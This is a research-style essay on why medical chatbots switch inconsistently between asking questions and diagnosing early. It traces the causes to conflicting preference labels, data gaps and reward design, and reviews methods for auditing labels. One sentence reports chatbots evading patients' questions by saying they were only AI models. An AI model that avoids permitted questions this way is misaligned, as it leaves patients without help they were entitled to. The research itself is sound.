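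Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, independently suggested the same cause, but they did not retrain the model with different labels, so it remains a conjecture. They sorted GPT-4's replies into types, including direct answers, hedged answers that cover several possibilities, up to three clarifying questions, and "interrogation" with more than three. GPT-4 mostly answered directly even when a request lacked essential details. When instructed to ask about important missing details, it favoured interrogation if a request was very vague. Changing the instructions can thus turn a model that answers too soon into one that asks too many questions, which is another reason to check the instructions before attributing the problem to the labels.

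*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) provides the best evidence that preference data can discourage questions. In UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system supplied the preferences, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained questions, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on this dataset with DPO and had successive versions of the model play a supporter in conversations with distressed people. As training went on, the model's timing of follow-up and clarifying questions matched that of human supporters less and less. Models tuned on human preferences also acknowledged people and asked them questions less often than before tuning.

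The model asked follow-up questions in 20.0% of its turns before DPO and 16.0% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Clarifying questions stayed below 1%. The preference against questions could explain why a model rarely asks them, but it would not by itself make a model alternate between asking and answering.

Showing physicians only the next reply could cause the inconsistency indirectly, by bringing the labels closer to a tie. Suppose 70% of physicians would prefer a question if they saw the whole consultation, but only 52% do when they see just the next reply. By the split-label calculation, with beta at 0.1 and even reference odds, the model would then ask 69% of the time instead of nearly always. Both the disagreement and the way of collecting labels would have contributed, and changing either could restore steady behaviour.

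Models also often answer too early in tasks where annotators have little reason to split into opposing groups. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gave models programming and mathematics problems a piece at a time. Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Newer models differ widely in how readily they ask for clarification. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tested when models do this before answering factual questions. K2-V2 almost never asked and succeeded 39% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about one question and succeeded 73% of the time. These differences might come from any stage of training, so they don't favour one explanation over another.

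### Gaps in the supervised data

Before preference tuning, developers usually train a model to imitate example conversations. If the examples rarely cover a type of situation, the model may handle it differently each time, even if no two examples contradict each other.

Murphy and Saenz tested this in the diagnostic clinic. They trained the model on consultations from the best possible policy, which always follows the same rule, but left out most or all of the high-risk patients. When they removed all the high-risk patients, the model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of them, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled conversations. They then tested the second model on 200 new cases, 14 of them high-risk. In every high-risk case, at least one of its twelve attempts was close to optimal, but its average reward on those cases was −0.285.

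The model must therefore have handled the same patient well in some attempts and badly in others. This is closer to strategy inconsistency than anything observed in the three studies of conflicting preferences, and it arose from examples that contained no disagreement. But Murphy and Saenz do not say how the good and bad attempts differed. In the bad ones, the model may have gathered similar evidence and then chosen the wrong action.

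Further training with GRPO, again in single runs, did not solve the problem. When training gave credit for informative questions, the average reward on high-risk cases rose to 0.092, but the share of those cases with at least one near-optimal attempt fell from 100% to 14%. With decoupled training, that share was 36%, and the average number of questions rose from 3.0 to 4.3. A developer whose model is inconsistent on rare cases should therefore add examples of them before trying to fix the problem with rewards.

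Training examples also appear to strongly influence whether a model asks a clarifying question or answers. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that supervised training quickly improved this choice on a question-answering benchmark, although the models' final answers remained much less accurate. This makes it plausible that models trained without good examples would choose inconsistently.

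### A proposed experiment

The proposed experiment is to train several copies of one model on the same conversations, changing only the preference labels, and compare how much each copy's behaviour varies.

Suppose there are 10,000 preference pairs. Half compare a question with an early diagnosis, and the other half compare two replies that use the same strategy but differ in quality. Camp A always prefers the question and camp B always prefers the diagnosis, but they agree on which replies are better within a strategy. It is best to begin with labels generated by these rules, because real physicians may not divide so neatly. There would be six sets of labels. The last column gives what the split-label calculation predicts with beta at 0.1 and even reference odds:

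| Labels | Predicted share of first replies that diagnose |
|---|---|
| Camp A only | Almost none |
| Camp B only | Almost all |
| 50% camp A, 50% camp B, assigned at random | About half |
| 60% camp A, 40% camp B, assigned at random | 2% |
| Camp A judges long messages, camp B short ones | Almost none after long messages, almost all after short ones |
| Camp A with 2,500 labels flipped at random | Almost none |

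The random flips test whether any large amount of contradictory data would have the same effect. This is a realistic possibility, since Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many individual annotators contradict themselves. In the 50/50 mixture, camp B's labels reverse camp A's choice on 2,500 of the 5,000 pairs that compare strategies. The control also reverses 2,500 labels, but spreads them over all 10,000 pairs, so 75% of the labels on strategy still favour the question. Flipping only labels on strategy would make the control useless, because the training data do not record who gave each label and the result would be practically the same dataset as the 50/50 mixture.

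In the proposed experiment, the two replies in each strategy pair should be equally well written and about the same length. Otherwise, an annotator who always favours questions in principle may still reject a clumsy one in favour of an excellent diagnosis. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that comparing a bad strategy carried out well with a good strategy carried out badly gives a confusing signal. In their work on mathematics, they trained models first to choose a strategy and then to carry it out, and the models' choice of strategy improved from 35–46% correct to 68–78%. They also changed other parts of the training, so separating the two steps may not account for all of the improvement.

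The main outcome is how much the turn at which the model commits to a diagnosis varies between conversations. For each test case, the experimenter runs 20 conversations with identical patient records, at the sampling temperature real users get, and calculates the standard deviation of that turn. The model's score is the average over all cases. A model that always commits at turn 4 scores 0, while one that commits at turn 2 half the time and turn 6 the other half scores about 2, though both have the same average turn. The experimenter should separately count conversations that never reach a diagnosis. The experimenter should also measure how often first replies agree, both for the same wording and across different wordings, to detect whether the model changes its behavior depending on message length.

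Each set of labels needs several training runs, each with a new random seed and a new random assignment of camps to pairs. A thousand conversations with one trained model would show a lot about that model but little about the general effect of its labels. In Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic clinic, the average number of questions varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. If the spread of commitment turns varied by 0.3 between runs, five runs per set would give a standard error of about 0.2 on the difference between two sets, which is small enough to detect a difference of half a turn. The full experiment would take 30 runs, which should be affordable for a small laboratory, since Bhandari and colleagues completed each of their DPO stages on a single graphics processor.

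If the 50/50 mixture produces a wider spread than the random flips or either camp alone, then conflict over strategy can make a model inconsistent. If the random flips widen the spread just as much, the amount of contradictory data matters more than what the annotators disagree about. If all six sets give about the same spread, the cause probably lies in the reference model or elsewhere in training. The calculation predicts steady behaviour for the 60/40 mixture, so a wide spread there would suggest that real training doesn't pool labels the way the formula assumes.

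A positive result with artificial camps would show only that such a conflict can cause the problem. The next step would be to repeat the experiment with physicians whose repeated choices show a stable preference for one strategy. The experiment could also add a set of labels from annotators who see the rest of the consultation before they judge. If every model then asks more questions, single-turn labelling was discouraging questions. If the spread in the 50/50 mixture also narrows, some of the apparent conflict came from how the labels were collected.

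### Signs in a model that has already been trained

Most developers will have one inconsistent model and no budget for 30 training runs, but they can still narrow down the cause. The easiest check is whether the model was trained on preference pairs labelled by several people. If it was not, conflicting preference labels cannot be responsible, as seems to be true of HuatuoGPT-II and DISC-MedLLM.

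The next check is to run the same cases on the reference model. If it was already just as inconsistent, preference tuning did not introduce the problem, though it may have failed to remove it. If the reference model was steady and the tuned model is not, something in preference tuning is the likely cause, and the pattern of behaviour offers further clues:

| Observation | Cause it favours |
|---|---|
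| Repeated samples differ mainly on cases where annotators split almost evenly | Conflicting labels |
| Strategy changes with an irrelevant feature of the message, and different annotators judged messages with and without it | Conflicting labels, unevenly assigned |
| The model rarely asks, even where annotators who see whole conversations agree that it should | Single-turn labelling |
| Questions become steadily rarer or more frequent during reinforcement learning while the reward rises | The design of the reward |
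| The model wavers on rare kinds of case and is steady on common ones | Gaps in the supervised data |
| The problem disappears when the standing instructions change | The instructions |

The first of these signs is easy to misread because models also vary on ambiguous cases for other reasons. The developer should therefore measure how much preference tuning changed the agreement among the model's answers on each case. If agreement fell from 0.9 in the reference model to 0.5 in the tuned model on cases where annotators split evenly, but stayed at 0.9 on equally ambiguous cases where they happened to agree, the difference would be hard to explain without the conflicting labels. If agreement fell equally on both, the labels would be a much less likely cause.

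The size of the split also helps identify the cause. If a model tuned with a small beta mixes strategies on cases where 80% of annotators agreed, something other than the disagreement is probably the cause, unless the reference model leaned strongly towards the minority's choice. The developer would need many labels per case to tell such a majority from a near-tie, because five annotators could easily split 3–2 even if the population they come from is divided 80–20.

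A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can repeat only the preference tuning, starting from the same reference model, with labels from annotators who share a preference. A second run should use the same number of labels drawn at random from all annotators, since a smaller dataset could itself change the behaviour. If, across a few seeds, the first run produces a consistent model and the second does not, the developer has good evidence that the annotators' disagreement caused the inconsistency in the original model.

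## Finding contradictory labels in a large dataset

Conflicting labels are hard to find in a large dataset because most pairs have only one label. Two physicians with opposite habits will rarely have judged the same pair, so their labels don't openly contradict each other. A developer who suspects that such conflicts made a model inconsistent has to infer them by comparing labels on similar pairs.

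### What one anonymous label per pair can't show

Suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs that compare a question with an early diagnosis. Each pair has one label, nobody recorded who gave it, and the question wins 60% of the time. At least four populations of physicians could have produced this result:

| Population | Question wins | Two physicians disagree on a pair | One physician switches when asked again |
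|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer the question, 40% always prefer the diagnosis | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Every physician wavers, picking the question 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always prefer the question, 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| All agree on every pair, and the question is better in 60% of pairs | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The developer can see only the 60%. A second label on each pair, from another physician, would show whether the physicians all agree, but not whether any disagreement comes from two opposing camps or from physicians who waver or guess. Ten more labels on each pair wouldn't show this either if each came from a different unknown person.

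Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this in general. They describe a comparison by its overall leaning, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of answers with no preference behind them. Anonymous forced choices determine the overall leaning but leave the other two open within wide limits. Repeated labels from the same person reveal the lasting disagreement, because

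$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person switches}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where τ is the variance between people in their average choice, counting the question as +1 and the diagnosis as −1. The gap is 48 points for the two camps and zero for the physicians who all waver. Letting annotators answer "no preference" exposes the guessing.

This takes a lot of labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels for each comparison and up to 64 repeats. No developer can afford that many labels for every pair, but they can for a type of pair, such as all those that compare a question with a diagnosis in non-urgent cases.

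*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) makes the stronger assumption that there are two camps, each following a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores. It shows that anonymous comparisons then determine both sets of scores for all but exceptional values. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that many other cases remain open. The 2022 result also requires the same items to be compared with each other repeatedly, as teams in a league are. Nearly every reply in chatbot data is new, so the result is of little direct use there.

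### Reward models that predict disagreement

When some pairs in a dataset have several labels each, a developer can train a model on those pairs to predict which of the remaining pairs annotators would disagree on. The usual tool is a distributional reward model, which predicts a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score.

Zhang and colleagues built two. The first gives each reply a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the scores of two replies differ by less than half a point, the model counts the pair as a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the distributions until the predicted share of each mark matches the share of annotators who gave it. To find divisive pairs, the researchers computed

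$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

with the weight λ tuned on 500 separate pairs. Low values, which mean close averages and wide spreads, suggest disagreement.

The second model predicts the share of HelpSteer2 annotators who would give a reply each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the shares for 1 and 5. The product is high only when the model predicts that a reply would get many of both scores.

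The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair ranks above a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two scores as the sign of disagreement:

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
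| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-class model | – | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model lost nothing in its main job, since it picked the preferred reply about as often as the ordinary models did.

A detector with an AUROC of about 0.6 helps a reviewer choose pairs, but not much. Suppose that 1,100 of 10,000 pairs are strongly divisive, roughly the rate in MultiPref, and that the reviewer has time for 1,000. A random selection would contain about 110 divisive pairs. The 1,000 pairs ranked highest by a detector with an AUROC of 0.615 would contain about 195, assuming that its scores for the two kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width. The reviewer would still miss more than 80% of the divisive pairs. With an AUROC of 0.648 and 15% of pairs divisive, as in HelpSteer2, the reviewer would find about 300 divisive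 pairs instead of 150.

The differences between the distributional models are also uncertain. Each test set had 500 pairs, of which perhaps 55 to 75 were strongly divisive, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04.

Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reward model got 0.400 on MultiPref, clearly worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking, so that the pairs with the largest score gaps are flagged first, would give 0.600, about as good as the new mean-and-variance model. This may not hold for other data, but it suggests that conflict may be more common among pairs with large score gaps than among pairs with nearly equal scores, where it seems natural to look.

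Zhang and colleagues also used the five-class model to search WildBench. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 had some replies that complied and others that refused, and eight were vague requests, such as a patient's first message. They didn't read a random sample for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the ranking helped to find such prompts.

For a dataset with no repeated labels at all, Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a cruder check on the dataset as a whole. They train a distributional reward model and compute

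$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average predicted variance}}$$

A low r² means that something missing from the text is influencing the labels, though careless labelling would presumably lower it too. With a mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. A second type of model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The combined data had the lowest r² under both models, but the first model's value for the combined data, 0.53, was the same as the second model's value for the harmlessness half, which was labelled to a single standard. No fixed threshold would therefore work for both models, so a developer has to compare r² for the whole dataset with r² for its parts.

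### Fixing the scale of the spread

A predicted spread is hard to interpret if the model learned it only from which reply won. If reply A leads reply B by 0.36 points on average and each score has a standard deviation of 1, about 60% of annotators will prefer A. The share is the same if A leads by 3.6 points and each standard deviation is 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the predicted choices don't change if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number, or if a constant is added to every mean.

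Stretching every spread by the same factor would do little harm to a ranking of pairs. But annotators only compare replies to the same message, so the factor can differ between messages without changing any prediction. The spread may therefore be wide for one patient and narrow for another even if nothing in the labels explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues' first model is less prone to this problem because its boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 points tie the scale to how strongly annotators preferred a reply.

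The remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels about each reply on its own, which Fang, Han and colleagues call anchors. They record whether the reply is better than a low threshold t₁ and whether it is better than a high threshold t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of people who answer yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve with those shares below them, then

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma z_1$$

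Suppose the thresholds are −1 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of physicians call a reply at least acceptable and 16% call it good, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If 60% call another reply at least acceptable and 40% call it good, its mean is also 0, but its standard deviation is about 3.9. Most physicians find the first reply acceptable but not good, and they disagree much more about the second.

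Fang, Han and colleagues report that anchors improved reward models on four datasets with divided labels, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In a simulation where they knew the true values, the method recovered both the means and the spreads. But for the real datasets, they made the anchors by scoring each reply with another reward model or a language model and splitting the scores at two thresholds. These scores reflect the automatic judge's opinion, so a spread fitted to them may have little to do with how much physicians disagree. A developer who wants to measure disagreement should get both anchors from the physicians, by asking them whether each reply is acceptable, which annotators should be marking anyway, and whether it is good.

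### Recovering camps of annotators

If the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can go beyond finding divisive pairs and check whether the same people are always on the same side. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) assumes that users belong to a few types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. Its algorithm groups users by their comparisons and estimates scores for each group. The number of comparisons it needs per type grows only a little faster than the number of types multiplied by the larger of the number of users and the number of items.

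That method was designed for a fixed list of items, so for chatbot replies it helps to reduce each pair to a choice between strategies. Very few labels per person are then enough. Suppose physicians in one camp pick the question 80% of the time and physicians in the other camp pick it 20% of the time. Assigning each physician to a camp by their majority choice would misplace about 6% of them after five pairs and fewer than 1% after twenty.

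A clustering program set to find two groups of annotators will return two even if no such groups exist. Gopinadh and colleagues recovered three groups, but they had simulated their raters in three groups. A sensible check is to form the groups from half of each annotator's labels and test whether group membership helps predict the other half.

Inattentive annotators complicate this. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is, and gives an example of how attention and preference can be confused. A fully attentive user who favours one option 60% of the time produces the same labels as one who always favours it but pays attention only 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. The method avoids this confusion by assuming that all users share the same underlying preference. An audit meant to find camps of annotators with different preferences can't rely on that assumption,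 so it has to measure attention with repeated pairs.

Distributional reward models can't make up for missing annotator identities. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out that a separate spread of scores for each output doesn't show which annotators hold which views. Suppose half of physicians like a question at the first turn and half like another at the second. The spreads are the same whether the same half likes both questions or each physician likes only one. In the first case, a conversation with both questions pleases half of the physicians and annoys the rest. In the second, every physician likes one question and dislikes the other. The researchers consider this loss of information harmless for single replies but serious for sequences of decisions, which include consultations.

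Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues try to recover a separate reward function for each group of annotators without knowing who belongs to which group. They start with a pool of random candidate functions, shuffle the labelled pairs and go through them in order. At each pair, they keep only the candidates that rank it as the annotator did. If none does, they keep them all. They repeat this with new shuffles, make small random changes to the surviving candidates and start again. Because earlier labels in a shuffle take priority, different shuffles favour functions that fit different groups. However, the supporting theorem assumes error-free labels. With real labels, a candidate could survive by fitting someone's misclicks, so a developer should treat the resulting groups as a guess to test on annotators with known identities.

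### Reading preferences from the text

A developer with only replies and labels can still find which qualities the labels favor, and whether different parts of the data favor opposite ones. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to do this. The method turns each reply in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using, on average, four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names it, and another checks the name against 300 more pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

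Across seven datasets, these features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a reply's win rate by 14 percentage points, while in LMArena, a collection of public votes on chatbots, refusing a request lowered it by 31. A developer who merged the two datasets would be training on opposite standards. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find the labels responsible. When they reversed the 1,000 LMArena labels where it was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

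Several features concern the choice between asking and answering:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving advice | +3 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 | 27% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
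| Reddit | Does not ask follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| LMArena | Answers immediately without clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| LMArena | Asks questions or gives caveats before answering | −4 | 11% |

The labels in HH-RLHF, Reddit and LMArena each appear to both favor and penalize replies that ask questions. Some of the smaller effects may be chance, and some descriptions combine several qualities, such as being concise and not asking questions. The conflict may be real in HH-RLHF, because its two halves reward different things, and a question is unhelpful when the user wants advice but safe when the advice would be harmful. However, the features explained HH-RLHF least well, capturing only 30% of the reward model's advantage. They describe only the replies, not the prompt, which matters for medical data because whether a question is appropriate depends on what the patient has said.

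When a dataset identifies its annotators, the same method can find the features they disagree about. Movva and colleagues applied it to Community Alignment, another public dataset, and let the effect of each feature vary from person to person. The most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Most annotators disliked it, but an estimated 18% preferred it. The calculation assumes that people's preferences follow a bell curve, so it measures how widely they differ but doesn't show whether they fall into distinct groups.

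*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles from preference labels. A language model reads each pair of replies with its label and proposes rules to explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program merges similar rules, tests how often each one agrees with the labels, and keeps the best. In a test on 13,000 labels, one rule favoured replies that emphasise neutrality over information. It matched 58.0% of the PRISM choices it applied to but only 40.8% of those in Chatbot Arena, so the two groups of annotators tended to have opposite preferences on this point.

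Findeis and colleagues also derived principles for two groups of PRISM participants from different regions, and concluded that one group preferred concise replies and the other detailed ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all 30 pairs for the first group were ones in which the model Mistral-7b had won, and all 80 for the second were ones in which Llama-2-7b had lost. Anything typical of Mistral's replies would have looked like a preference of the first group. There were also too few pairs to test the principles on new ones. They warn that a principle can match the labels without being the annotators' reason.

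The two methods complement each other. Movva and colleagues found that 43 of their 50 leading features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 principles, but the principles were broader and some added information the features lacked. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds readable features into the reward model, so a developer can see what raises a score. A model fitted to everyone's labels would still show only the combined result, so the developer would need to fit a separate model to each part of the data and compare them.

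### An audit of the clinical labels

When the developer already knows which behaviour is inconsistent, coding replies for that behaviour is simpler than relying on an automatic method to discover it. Suppose 20 physicians labelled a medical dataset, with pairs of replies assigned to them at random. A language model codes each reply as "asks", "diagnoses", "both" or "neither", and a physician checks a sample of the codes. The developer keeps the 8,000 pairs in which one reply only asks and the other only diagnoses. A second set of codes records the stage of the conversation and whether the case is urgent.

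The next step is to use half of the pairs to calculate how often each physician prefers the question, and to divide the physicians into the ten who favour questions most and the ten who favour them least. The other 4,000 pairs provide the win rates for comparing the two groups. Using the same labels for both steps would produce a gap even between physicians with identical preferences. If 20 such physicians each judged 75 evenly balanced pairs, the gap would be about nine points by chance.

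These are invented results:

| Type of case | Pairs | Question wins, first group | Question wins, second group | Question wins, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, first two turns | 500 | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Urgent, later | 500 | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Not urgent, first two turns | 1,500 | 88% | 16% | 52% |
| Not urgent, later | 1,500 | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| All | 4,000 | 46% | 17% | 32% |

The physicians' labels conflict only at the opening of non-urgent consultations. The physicians agree about urgent cases and largely agree about later turns, where gaps of two to four points could be chance. The fall from 52% to 28% as a non-urgent consultation goes on is not a contradiction, because physicians have more evidence by then. This pattern is not visible in the bottom row alone, which would suggest a general disagreement in which most labels favour diagnosing. The labels at the opening of non-urgent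 consultations are also close to a tie, so by the split-label calculation the model could mix the two strategies. These 1,500 pairs are the ones to review, relabel or give less weight.

The developer should rule out two other explanations. If the dataset's creators did not assign pairs at random, one group might have judged clearer cases, so the developer should compare physicians on similar cases or, better, on the same ones. The second group may just prefer longer replies, which the developer can check by rebuilding the table using only pairs whose two replies are similar in length.

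Without physician identities, the developer would see only the last column. The developer could still tell from the 52% that the opening of non-urgent consultations needs a closer look, but that figure could come from groups of physicians with opposing preferences, individual physicians who judge inconsistently, or real differences between patients. Buying a small set of new labels can settle this. For 200 of those pairs, the developer asks two physicians for a label and has one of them judge the pair again some weeks later. If the two groups in the table exist, and the pairs are much alike, two randomly chosen physicians will disagree on about 50% of pairs, while one physician will switch on only about 24%. If all the physicians are just inconsistent, the two figures will be about the same.

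## Replacing conflicting judgements with written rules and staged rewards

Once a developer knows which labels conflict, the remedy depends on what the annotators were supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to assess. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can exercise authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect.

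How to treat a disagreement depends on the annotators' role. When annotators extend the designers' judgement, a label the designers reject is a mistake, and they can overrule it. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. When annotators supply evidence about a fact, someone in a disagreement is wrong, but it may be the designers. When they supply evidence about a population's preferences, the split is part of the answer, and a majority vote would discard it. When they have authority, how to count their votes is a question of fairness.

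Instructions often don't make clear whose standards annotators should apply. Coyne points out that annotators told to check that replies are helpful, truthful and harmless can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's, and suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low. Physicians asked only which reply is better face the same uncertainty. One may choose the reply the developer seems to want, while another chooses the one they would give in their own clinic. Specifying whose judgement to apply might remove some of this conflict.

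Coyne recommends dividing a task into parts and choosing a role for each. Evidence should decide whether one more question would make a diagnosis more accurate, because that is a factual matter. When asking first and guessing first work equally well, the choice is closer to a matter of style, and Coyne largely leaves it to the designers. Written rules suit matters of style best, because the designers can pick one approach and only need a way to apply it to thousands of replies.

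### A flowchart instead of competing labels

Dou and colleagues wrote such rules for medical consultations. Their flowchart has three goals: verify the patient's condition, give a diagnosis or name the tests needed for one, and explain the treatment. Three further rules constrain how the doctor pursues these goals. One requires the doctor to answer the patient's questions, which some chatbots avoided by saying they were only AI models.

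To apply the rules automatically, the researchers trained a model to score compliance. At least three annotators scored each segment from 400 online consultations, from 0 (the doctor ignored the rule) to 2 (the doctor followed it fully). ChatGPT proposed the scores and the annotators corrected them. Dou and colleagues found that this made the annotators more consistent, though some of the agreement may come only from starting with the same proposed scores. On 600 test samples, the model gave exactly the right score 62.1% of the time and avoided confusing full compliance with none 88.3% of the time. Its scores varied from run to run, so the researchers averaged the scores from five runs.

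They then needed pairs of replies to compare. They cut 4,000 real consultations at a random point and kept what the doctor said next, along with the rest of the conversation, as one candidate. ChatGPT wrote a competing continuation in the style of a doctor from a different consultation. Each candidate thus came with several future turns, and its total score was

$$s = v_0 + 0.65\,v_1 + 0.65^2\,v_2$$

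where v₀ measures compliance after the candidate reply, and v₁ and v₂ measure it after the doctor's next two replies.

Each v is a weighted sum of the rule scores, and the weights depend on the order of events. If the doctor has not yet verified the patient's condition, a diagnosis earns only a tenth of its normal credit. Breaking a constraint reduces the credit for a goal to 80%. The constraints themselves have a weight of 0.1, so being polite can't make up for a missing diagnosis.

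A simplified example shows what the weights do. Suppose a doctor gives two replies, follows all the constraints, and earns 2 points for each goal achieved so far. Suppose also that the scorer gives credit for questions that come after a diagnosis. Leaving out the constraints, which add the same amount every time, the totals are:

| The doctor's two replies | Plain sum of rule scores | Order-dependent weights |
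|---|---|---|
| Questions, then a diagnosis | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| A diagnosis, then questions | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Questions both times | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| A diagnosis both times | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The two styles of physician tie if their points are simply added up. The order-dependent weights break the tie in favour of asking first. Looking ahead also matters, because after one reply a doctor who will soon diagnose and one who will keep asking forever both have 2 points, and their scores differ only once the next turn is counted.

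Dou and colleagues discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than one point, kept the 2,000 with the largest differences, and trained the chatbot on them with DPO. They decided against reinforcement learning on the score itself because real conversations sometimes have to depart from the flowchart, and they feared that a model trained to maximize the score would become incoherent.

### What the improvement shows about the cause

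The researchers tested the method on 72 simulated patients. Two doctors marked each conversation against a checklist of key symptoms, tests and diseases. These are the results for the versions built on Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese language model:

| Training | Key symptoms found | Key tests found | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| Plain sum, one reply | 5.1% | 40.7% | 43.7% |
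| Plain sum, two replies | 9.5% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| Plain sum, three replies | 19.7% | 31.3% | 42.6% |
| Order-dependent weights, one reply | 18.9% | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Order-dependent weights, two replies | 21.6% | 32.0% | 49.5% |
| Order-dependent weights, three replies | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |

The full method also raised the share of correct diagnoses from 33.8% to 54.4% for a model built on Qwen. With 72 cases, each diagnosis figure has a standard error of up to six points, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, though the improvements of 18 and 21 points in two models probably are not.

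The method works, but that doesn't confirm the suspected cause. The model in the first row had no preference tuning, so conflicting preference pairs can't explain its poor results.

The other rows suggest that consistent labels alone achieve little. All six tuned versions learned from a single automatic scorer with one set of rules, but with a plain sum over three replies, correct diagnoses rose by only 3.5 points. Most of the gain came from also rewarding the goals in the right order, over a long enough stretch of the conversation. Scoring one reply with a plain sum halved the share of symptoms the model found. A reply that names a disease and a treatment meets two goals at once, while a question meets only one, so this scoring rewards hasty diagnosis even without any disagreement between annotators.

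Part of the improvement may also come from the model offering fewer possible diseases, since the checklist counted a diagnosis as a failure if it listed four or more. DISC-MedLLM found about as many key symptoms as the best version in the table but made a correct diagnosis only 41.3% of the time, and Dou and colleagues describe it as less confident in its diagnoses. It also found fewer of the key tests, which could explain some of the gap. Since the test ran at temperature 0, it can't show whether the flowchart made the model's strategy more consistent.

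### Separate rewards for each stage

Chengfeng Dou, the lead author of the 2024 paper, later worked on a much larger medical model. The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, replaced the flowchart with rubrics, which are lists of separately checkable criteria. Each criterion i has a weight w_i between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things the model should avoid. A language model decides whether each criterion applies to the conversation (a_i = 1) or not (a_i = 0), and the reward is

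$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The second term in the numerator shifts the result so that it always lies between 0 and 1.

The woman with abdominal pain could be covered by three invented criteria: the model asks where the pain began (6), asks about vomiting or fever (4), and names a disease before asking anything (−10). A model that asks both questions without guessing gets 1. One that guesses and then asks both questions gets 0.5. If the penalty for guessing were −2, the same conversation would get 0.83. The dispute between the two styles of physician thus becomes a choice about the size of the penalty, which the designers have to make and can defend or change.

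The team also split each consultation into four stages: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing laboratory tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, so a lucky guess at the end doesn't make up for a poor history. Murphy and Saenz similarly separated asking from acting. In Baichuan-M3's training, a conversation advances to the next stage only if its score at the current one is high enough. This keeps early mistakes out of later training, but it may also leave the model with little practice at diagnosing from the incomplete histories that real patients often give.

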